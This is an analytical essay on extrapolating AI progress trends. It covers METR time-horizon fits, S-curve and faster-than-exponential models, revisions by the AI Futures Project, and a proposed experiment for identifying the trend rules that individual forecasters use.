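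July is best treated as an approximate date. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them with AI answers to different questions. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that most of them worked alone on those questions and rarely updated their answers, unlike in their normal work.

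Another weakness of market questions is that some systems see the current market price and can copy it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price by August, after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

The leading entrants had also changed. The original trend came from models with simple prompts and no access to news, while the top system in July, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines several models. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind such specialised systems and predicted that they would match top humans by the end of the year. The original date of November 2026 may therefore be a little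 early for general-purpose models.

Contests with current human forecasters support the finding of near-parity between AI and humans. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant.

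The same rule would have failed on Wilson's series. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 over the next three. A straight line through those results would have pointed to a wider gap, but by spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points.

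## Should an AI trend be continued, bent or steepened?

Two forecasters can extrapolate the same AI trend and reach very different forecasts because one extends a steady exponential while the other bends it into an S-curve or makes it steeper. The main dispute of this kind is about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

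METR tests AI agents mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

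Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

The curve averages out large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

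In March 2025, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and gave three doubling times, depending on the year the fit starts: 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new test. Another year of growth at those three rates would raise it to about 19, 37 or 93 hours.

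Some of the steepening came from the new tasks. On the old test, the doubling time from 2023 onward was 165 days. The new test lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

METR later estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in May 2026, about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test has too few tasks that the best models fail. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

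*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a warning from METR's David Rein about how noisy the Opus 4.6 estimate is, and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. By November, METR had put the measurement problem in the title of its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

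### An S-curve already past its midpoint

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models. The curve's midpoint, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and METR's estimates for leading models shortly before and after that date were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been somewhere near three and a half hours.

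The table shows how little the 2025 data could do to separate such a curve from its rivals. The three curves are illustrations, with settings chosen to run close to METR's original estimates:

- The S-curve has a ceiling of 220 minutes and the midpoint that Ge and colleagues found.
- The exponential passes through 95 minutes on that date and doubles every 165 days.
- The faster curve starts from the same point with a doubling of 150 days, and each later doubling takes 10% less time.

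| Date | METR's estimate | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 56 min | 68 min | 62 min | 62 min |
| April 2025 | 94 min | 88 min | 77 min | 76 min |
| August 2025 | 138 min | 136 min | 123 min | 125 min |
| November 2025 | 173 min | 173 min | 191 min | 206 min |
| December 2026 | | 3.6 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| December 2027 | | 3.7 hours | 73 hours | 760 hours |

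In November 2025, the curves ranged from 173 to 206 minutes, all within METR's interval of 81 to 411 minutes for that month's model. By November 2027, the highest forecast is about 200 times the lowest.

Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they minimised errors in minutes and METR minimised errors in logarithms. Measuring errors in minutes gives the early models almost no influence on the fit. The S-curve in the table gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 22 seconds, but METR measured 5.4 minutes. This error, a factor of 15, adds no more to the squared error than missing the November 2025 model by five minutes.

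Later models soon passed the ceiling. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model wasn't among the 15, and the estimate's interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours.

Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also proposed a second model, which is harder to reject. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the later training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the product growing almost exponentially until the last one levels off too. They put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, and their second model stays close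 to METR's exponential until about July, so METR's estimates up to May can't show whether the predicted flattening came.

### Calling the bend too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone happens to analyse it. His main example of this assumption is the single S-curve. He also cites repeated forecasts that solar power would stop accelerating and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off.

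A forecaster who understands what drives a trend can estimate its limit. Alexander suggests that anyone who doesn't should assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least another t years is T/(T + t). Dating the AI trend from 2019 makes T seven years, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

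The answer depends on when the trend began. If the current trend began with a speed-up in 2024, T is two years and the trend has a 50% chance of ending within another two. Alexander also picked cases where forecasters expected a slowdown too soon. Schnaars reviewed business forecasts for new products and technologies and found that most were too high, so his review would supply examples of the opposite mistake.

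### Growth that keeps speeding up

The AI Futures Project published its "AI 2027" scenario in April 2025 with a forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. Its forecasters put about 40% probability on each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, and added that effect separately.

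If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D. The forecasters used 4.5 months for D, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. With a 5% reduction this happens after 90 months, and with 15% after 30. The original forecast treated the 10% as certain, but a later version allowed it to vary.

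A computational physicist who examined the code made this objection, among others. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. He also found that the chart on the scenario's website hadn't been produced by the model, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed that the chart didn't represent the model. The project defends the formula by saying that it needs to hold only until AI matches the best programmers.

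The steep curve has predicted reasonably well so far. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for a model released in February 2025. Fourteen months later, around the time of Mythos Preview, the curve gives 2 hours 54 minutes, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 2 hours 10 minutes. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. But one noisy measurement can't establish that doublings will keep getting shorter, and a single jump in the growth rate would also explain it.

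### A break between two straight lines

On a log scale, a single jump in the growth rate appears as two straight lines with different slopes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in METR's series in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. In Epoch AI's own benchmark index, the break comes in April 2024, and growth is 90% faster afterwards.

A broken line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out that an extra parameter can just match the last data point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore tests how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and for those three the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the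 rest. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

A forecaster who accepts the break must still predict what happens next. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year by early 2026, but expects slower growth once companies can no longer rapidly raise the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Either the faster-than-exponential curve or a single break late in 2024 could produce these shortening doubling times.

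### Does the trend hold outside the benchmark?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR used unrealistic tasks and timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability.

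In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argued that growth is slower in real work too. He used data from inside AI companies to estimate an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's series are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The gap would matter less if it stayed constant, since a 33-fold gap is a lag of less than two years at one doubling every 131 days. But Naam found that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

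OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates that allow a rough check. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit a logistic curve, as METR does, the 50% time horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of around 19 months.

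The same data can support both sides. Agents improved quickly on long tasks they used to fail, but they remained less reliable on short tasks than one would expect from METR's test. However, the 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from two points, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, raises the more basic objection that extrapolating from what AI can already do misses abilities it doesn't have yet. For instance, METR's series contained no reasoning models before late 2024, so no curve fitted to it then could have anticipated how much they would add. The objection does not favour any one curve. A new ability could steepen the trend, but AI with a time horizon of several weeks on software tasks might still lack an ability that most jobs require.

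### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, a second series appeared to show a much sharper break. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

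The choice of trend line greatly changes a forecast. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

But the old rate averages over a very uneven period. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023, then hardly changed for almost three years. The recent fall is about twice as fast as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and looks seven times as fast only when compared with an average that includes the long flat stretch. Zvi also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the trend is a measurement artifact, but Zvi doubts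 that it is.

The cause of the break matters as much as its size. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the delayed research and spare computing power all at once. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. If they are right, the steep trend may be a period of catching up that ends once the backlog is used up. If automation becomes the main cause, the trend could steepen further.

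Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. METR's time horizon grew from minutes to hours while OpenAI's loss barely changed.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The group behind AI 2027 has changed its forecasts in both directions.

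| Date | Forecast | New evidence or method |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with AI matching the best programmers in early 2027 | Time horizons and other benchmarks |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | New model with limits on power, data centres and chips |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | METR's enlarged test, among other things |
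| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | Speed-up that AI gives to programmers |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

The rows are not one continuous series. The milestones differ, the 2027 scenario was not any author's median forecast, and the December 2025 dates are the model's representative values, as reported by 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The cleanest comparison is in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more than a year within about three months. The first reason the update lists is the switch to METR's enlarged test, which changed the measured trend partly by changing the tasks.

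By August the project had come to favour extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, rather than time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and that forecasters disagree strongly about whether the time-horizon trend should steepen.

The November revision was much larger. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that scores on the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

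Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, the median date for AI that could replace the best researchers became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

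This revision depends heavily on the 80% figure, and Anthropic had METR redact some of the supporting evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If AI were responsible for only 30% of the acceleration, the speed-up would be about 1.3x instead of 1.7x.

### Switching or updating?

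People in the laboratory markets seemed to move towards rules that had recently forecast well, and the AI Futures Project's revisions could be the same behaviour. But someone who updates correctly on evidence also moves towards rules that have forecast well. In the switching model, a rule's target share is proportional to exp(β × score), where the score is minus the sum of past squared errors, with older errors given less weight. If old errors instead count in full, everyone reconsiders each time, and β is 1/(2σ²), where σ is the typical size of a random error, the shares are exactly those of a Bayesian who began with equal confidence in every rule and expects normally distributed errors.

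A forecaster who uses the standard memory setting of 0.7 and revises quarterly gives an error from a year ago only 24% as much weight as the latest one, while a Bayesian would weight both equally. Unlike that forecaster, a Bayesian also reacts less to a noisy measurement than to a precise one and considers why the forecast was wrong. For example, a fall in OpenAI's loss should shift a long-term forecast less if it came from a backlog of research than if it came from automation, even though the forecast error is the same.

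Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched new evidence, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. They also considered whether the model itself was wrong, which can also be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% credence to a model under which the result had a 4% chance, and 10% to a rival under which it had a 30% chance. After the result, credence in the rival rises to 45%. Bayesian updating can therefore produce an abrupt shift between models after one large error.

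Other signs suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly. All three of the project's revisions in 2026 brought the dates forward. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says that many people made updates in November that they should have made months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. He also worries that some people are now overreacting.

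Ajeya Cotra's revision is just as hard to classify. In January, according to Planned Obsolescence, her 80th percentile for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she expected it to pass 100 hours. But she relied less on the new model's noisy score than on which long tasks it had solved, and a rule based only on the last forecast error would leave out that evidence.

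Forecasters could show whether they are updating or switching rules by writing down, before a result arrives, how far each possible value would move their dates. A forecaster who is updating should then move by about that amount, or by less if the measurement is noisier than expected. One who is switching would respond to the size of the miss, and would gradually return to the old rule after it happened to do well for a few quarters.

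## How could a study identify the rules that AI forecasters use?

No published study seems to have fitted trend heuristics to individual people's forecasts of AI. Surveys such as the one in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mostly ask each person for one forecast per indicator, which is too few to recover a rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes trend extrapolation as a method that organisations apply to data, rather than a habit to look for in people. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), gave high priority to checking forecasts whose outcomes are still partly open, but such checks measure a forecast's accuracy and don't identify the rule behind it.

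The closest experiments are in Meikle's *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018). In one, 802 people estimated how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years ahead and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.29, versus 4.54 among people who had compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. The gap is small, but it suggests that people don't always accept the consequences of a growth rate they have just chosen.

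Meikle also expected lay people to give later dates than experts for machines that can do most human jobs, but the lay median was 2040 and the expert median was 2045. So people can underestimate exponential growth in an arithmetic problem without giving late dates for AI. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* describes a later version of the work, which has two experiments on the same biases. None of this work followed one person's forecasts of a series from round to round, so it can't show which rule anyone used.

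### One forecast fits many rules

Suppose an indicator has gone from 100 to 200 to 400 and someone forecasts 528. Three different rules could produce that forecast. The person may be following the trend on a log scale with γ = 0.4, following it on an ordinary scale with γ = 0.64 (adding 128 after a rise of 200), or adding 32% to the latest value regardless of the trend. The table shows what someone using each rule would forecast if the value before 400 had been different.

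| Last two values | γ = 0.4, log scale | γ = 0.64, ordinary scale | Always adds 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 400 | 528 | 528 | 528 |
| 300, 400 | 449 | 464 | 528 |
| 50, 400 | 919 | 624 | 528 |

Small changes make the two scales hard to tell apart, because the difference between 449 and 464 is within the error of anyone reading a chart. A large jump makes them easy to distinguish, and longer horizons also help. If the first two people keep applying their rules to their own forecasts, they reach 632 and 717 after five steps.

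### A proposed experiment

Nobody has run the study proposed below. It combines methods from the laboratory studies of price, inflation and chart forecasting.

Each participant forecasts a benchmark score, the training compute of the leading AI model and the price of a fixed amount of computation. They complete four blocks of eight rounds, and each block starts by showing them eight past values of each indicator. In every round, they forecast all three indicators one, two and four rounds ahead, then see the next actual values. Each participant makes 288 forecasts in total, which would take about 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

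Participants know that the histories are simulated. In two of the blocks, the series have their real names and are presented as part of a history in which AI developed differently. In the other two, the series are called A, B and C, and participants are told only the maximum possible score. Comparing the two kinds of block shows how much people rely on what they know about AI. The computer randomizes the order of the blocks.

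It also assigns each person either linear or logarithmic charts for compute and price for the whole study. If the scale changed between blocks, a change in someone's rule could be a reaction to the new chart. If γ has a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, the study would need about 250 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in average γ between them.

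Payment depends on accuracy. In an experiment described in Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues' *Online Appendix for “Managing Self-organization of Expectations through Monetary Policy”*, each person forecast both inflation and the output gap, and a random draw at the end decided which total score counted for pay. A similar draw among three indicators would give people a reason to take all of them seriously.

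The payment formula also affects what people should report. If pay falls linearly with the error, they should report the median of what they expect, but if it falls with the squared error, they should report the average, which can be much higher for a quantity that might double or quadruple. A linear penalty is safer here. For compute and price, the penalty should depend on the ratio between forecast and outcome, because measuring errors in raw units would make the last few rounds matter far more than the others.

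### Changing the history

Researchers who write the histories themselves can also change one score and measure how the forecast changes. Suppose the score has gone from 30 to 40 and a participant forecasts 46. In another block, the same participant sees the same history with a last score of 46 instead of 40, and forecasts 55.6. The last score is 6 points higher and the forecast is 9.6 points higher, so the forecast rises by 1.6 points for each point added to the last score. A trend-follower's forecast is the last score plus γ times the last change, so each added point should raise it by 1 + γ. If this participant follows trends, γ is therefore 0.6.

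A forecaster who adds 6 points to any score would have forecast 52, a slope of 1, while one who had 46 in mind as a plausible level might not have changed their forecast at all.

One slope still isn't enough to identify the rule. The slope is also 1.6 if the history has five values and the person uses the anchoring-and-adjustment rule with the average of those values as the long-run level. A study can distinguish the two rules by changing the value before last.

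| Rule | Forecast change when the last value rises by 1 | Forecast change when the value before it rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 |
| Adaptive, w = 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Trend-following, γ = 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Anchoring-and-adjustment, average of five values | 1.6 | −0.9 |

The adaptive rule has a small positive figure in the last column because the earlier value has already influenced the previous forecast.

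People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers need many such pairs. If repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, one pair of histories that differ by 6 points gives a slope with a standard error of 0.47, which is too large to reliably separate γ = 0.6 from the naive rule. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 22 pairs, or about six if the histories differ by 12 points. But a large change can look like a break in the trend, and people may treat a break differently. The two versions should also appear far apart in the session, because a participant who recognises the first one may respond to the alteration itself.

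### Estimating a person's rule

The rounds that don't involve altered histories can go into a regression. For each person and indicator, it would be

F − L = a + γ(L − P) + λ(F′ − L) + μ(M − L) + error

As before, F is the forecast for the next round, L and P are the last two values, and F′ is the person's earlier forecast of L. M is the average of the values shown so far. The constant a captures general optimism, or a habit of adding the same amount each time.

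If every coefficient is zero, the person uses the naive rule. If only γ is nonzero and it is positive, the person follows the trend. If only λ is nonzero and it is between 0 and 1, the person uses the adaptive rule, with w = 1 − λ. Anchoring-and-adjustment has γ = 1 and μ = ½. Subtracting L from the forecast matters because otherwise any rule that stays near the last value would seem to explain almost all the variation in forecasts.

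Assenza and colleagues estimated a similar equation for 102 people, leaving out the first 14 periods, when participants were still experimenting. They started with a general equation with ten coefficients and tested whether the simpler one fitted about as well. The simpler equation did for about 66% of the rules, and about 53% matched one of the standard heuristics exactly. This is encouraging for the method, but a test on 36 forecasts can easily miss a coefficient that matters. In nearly half the cases, the simpler equation's errors were also correlated from one period to the next, which suggests that the equation left something out or that the person's rule changed.

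Their series moved up and down around a stable level, whereas AI series mostly grow. If compute rises by exactly 0.7 orders of magnitude every round, the regression can't separate a from γ. A person who always forecasts a rise of 0.35 may be halving the trend or adding 0.35 regardless of the trend. The simulated series therefore need growth rates that vary.

Researchers would run the regression in ordinary units and in logs, and for scores, in logits. They would keep the version that best predicts the person's forecasts in a block left out of the estimation, measuring all errors in the same units. Before recruiting anyone, they should also run the analysis on simulated participants whose rules they know, to check that it recovers those rules, such as γ = 0.6 for a participant simulated with that value.

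### Testing for one rule across indicators

The first forecast in each block has no earlier forecast to compare with, which leaves 28 usable one-step forecasts per indicator and 84 in total. To test whether a person uses the same γ for all three, researchers fit the data twice, once with separate coefficients and once with a single γ. They then calculate

F-statistic = [(S₁ − S₃) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₃ ÷ 72]

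S₁ and S₃ are the sums of squared errors with one γ and with three, after dividing each indicator's errors by their usual size. The 2 is the number of coefficients saved by using one γ instead of three, and the 72 is the 84 forecasts minus 12 coefficients. If S₁ is 10 and S₃ is 9, the statistic is 4.0. This is above the 5% threshold of about 3.1, so this person's γs probably differ.

With 500 participants, about 25 would cross that threshold by chance even if everyone used a single γ. It is just as easy to miss a real difference. If each γ has a standard error of 0.2, the 95% interval for the difference between two of them extends about 0.55 either way, so someone with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8 could easily appear to use only one. Reporting the estimated differences with their intervals is more informative than counting how many people appear to use a single γ.

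Researchers can also check whether a person's coefficients are similar only by chance. They pair each person's γ for compute with the γ for price of someone else chosen at random, and repeat this many times. If people's own coefficients are no closer together than the random pairs, there is no evidence of a personal rule.

To test coherence, the experiment can have participants also forecast training spending in some rounds, since spending equals compute multiplied by its price. Someone who expects compute to quadruple and its price to fall by 30% should expect spending to rise to 2.8 times its current level. If they say it will double, their forecasts are inconsistent by a factor of 1.4. As with the coefficients, researchers can compare this gap with the gap when the spending forecast comes from someone else who saw the same series.

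Compute and the benchmark score have no exact relation in reality, but researchers can build one into the simulation and tell half the participants about it. They can then raise the last value of compute, without changing the score's history, and see whether participants change their forecasts of the score. Participants may not respond to the change in compute. Inflation and output influenced each other in the study by Assenza and colleagues, but in about 75% of the forecasting rules they estimated, the past values of the other variable could be dropped without a significant loss of fit.

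### Testing for switching

Assenza and colleagues also plotted individual forecasts and found people who seemed to change their rule. One participant extrapolated inflation strongly at first, then much more weakly from about period 20, and ended with something like the adaptive rule. Such charts are only suggestive, because anyone who looks through enough of them will find a few apparent switches.

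A better test gives people the same recent values after different earlier ones. One group sees 10, 20, 30, 40 and another sees 25, 35, 30, 40. Both series end by rising from 30 to 40, so a trend-follower with a fixed γ makes the same forecast in each. But full trend-following would have predicted the last two values exactly in the first series and missed both by 15 in the second, where the naive rule did better. Someone who moves towards rules that have worked should therefore forecast less growth after the second series. A real test would use longer series, since the earlier evidence suggests that people change rules slowly.

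The second series also looks flatter overall, so a person who judges the slope by eye would forecast less growth without having learned from any error. To rule this out, half the participants forecast the series one round at a time, which lets them experience their errors, and the other half see it all at once. If forecasts for the two series differ more in the first group, its members have responded to how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

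Researchers can let γ depend on recent results across the whole session by replacing it in the regression with γ + κS. S is the naive rule's recent squared errors minus the trend rule's, divided by the usual size of that difference. If κ is positive, the person follows trends more after trend-following has worked. This could come from switching between two rules or from gradual tuning. Switching should produce forecasts that cluster around two values of γ, with few in between, while tuning should produce more intermediate values.

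### Ceilings, dates and definitions

A ceiling on scores can make it hard to tell which rule a person uses. Someone who follows trends with γ = 0.6 on a logit scale would forecast 89.2% after seeing a score rise from 75% to 85%, and 95.4% if it rose from 75% to 91%. Their forecast rises by 1.03 points for each extra point in the last score, almost exactly as under the naive rule. In the middle of the range, the same person's forecast would rise by about 1.6 points. The simulated scores should therefore cover the middle of the range as well as the top.

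For real data, researchers could use a combined index, such as the capability scale that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds from many benchmarks. But what goes into such an index can change during a study, and forecasters may not have an intuitive sense of what a point on it means.

Real AI series are also short. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), METR's time-horizon data covered 32 models from February 2019 to November 2025, and its own trend line used only the ten whose names contained "gpt". Someone who made one real forecast a quarter would need seven years to make the 28 that the laboratory collects in an hour.

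The models also come out at irregular intervals. Suppose the score rose from 30 to 40 in two months and a person forecasts 46 for six months from now. The forecast rise is 6 points, so γ is 0.6 relative to the last change of 10 points. But at the same pace the score would rise by 30 points in six months, and relative to that γ is 0.2. Some forecasters may think in months and others in model releases. Varying the intervals at random in a few blocks would show which of the two each forecaster uses.

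An outdated starting value causes similar confusion. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about METR's 80% time horizon in spring 2026, the median forecast was 1.2 doublings above the survey's starting value, but only 0.13 doublings above the result METR published before the survey closed. A study could remove most of the ambiguity by recording when each person answered and asking for the latest value they know of.

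Definitions can shift too. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that a count of operations depends on their numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one or two. Counting double throughout doesn't change γ, but if the data source starts counting double partway through, the data will show a doubling that never happened.

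### News, chatbots and waiting

Participants who recognise a real series may remember the outcome instead of forecasting it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a human test on 100 past AI advances, in which people had to skip any question about an event they thought they recognised. This prevents some cheating, but the best-informed people skip the most, so the remaining answers come disproportionately from those who follow the field less. A better design collects the forecast first and asks about recognition afterwards. Simulated histories have no outcome to remember, although participants' recent reading about AI may still influence their forecasts.

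Paying study participants for accuracy gives them a reason to ask a chatbot. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which people forecasting with AI did at least as well as people without it. Less skilled participants would probably be most tempted, and the study would end up measuring the chatbot's rule instead of their own.

A supervised laboratory session would prevent participants from using AI to answer, but few senior AI researchers would travel to one. In an online study, researchers could give the same charts to the leading AI models and check whether any participant's answers are unusually close to the models' answers. They could also openly allow AI use in one randomly chosen group. Many professionals presumably use AI for their real forecasts, in which case banning it would make the study less realistic.

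The hardest problem is how long it takes to check long-range forecasts. Sempere notes that long-range questions allow few cycles of predicting, checking and improving. Forecasting "no change" can also look very accurate for years and then fail badly. Asking forecasters what another group will predict in a year gives a quicker result, but it measures their beliefs about that group.

The proposed experiment avoids the wait only because it uses artificial histories, so its results need to be checked against real forecasts. The same people could forecast real indicators every quarter for two years. Researchers would then predict those forecasts in two ways, once using each person's coefficients from the experiment and once using the group's average γ for everyone. If the personal coefficients predict no better than the average, the experiment has measured how people handle charts rather than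 how they forecast AI.

It is practical to ask forecasters the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and 264 experts and superforecasters took both surveys. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These figures show how far opinions moved, but we can learn little about why they moved from two answers per person.

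### A lesson in wording

A survey question can easily measure something other than what researchers want to know. For example, the expert panel's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

As titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a person can give different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves. Suppose someone sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. They also think there is a 90% chance that most panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and a 20% chance that most would wrongly pick "rapid" if progress were slower. The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

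The percentage of panelists is also a different quantity, and the best answer depends on the scoring. If 49 of 57 panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13 otherwise, a forecaster should answer 21 if scored on squared error and 13 if scored on absolute error.

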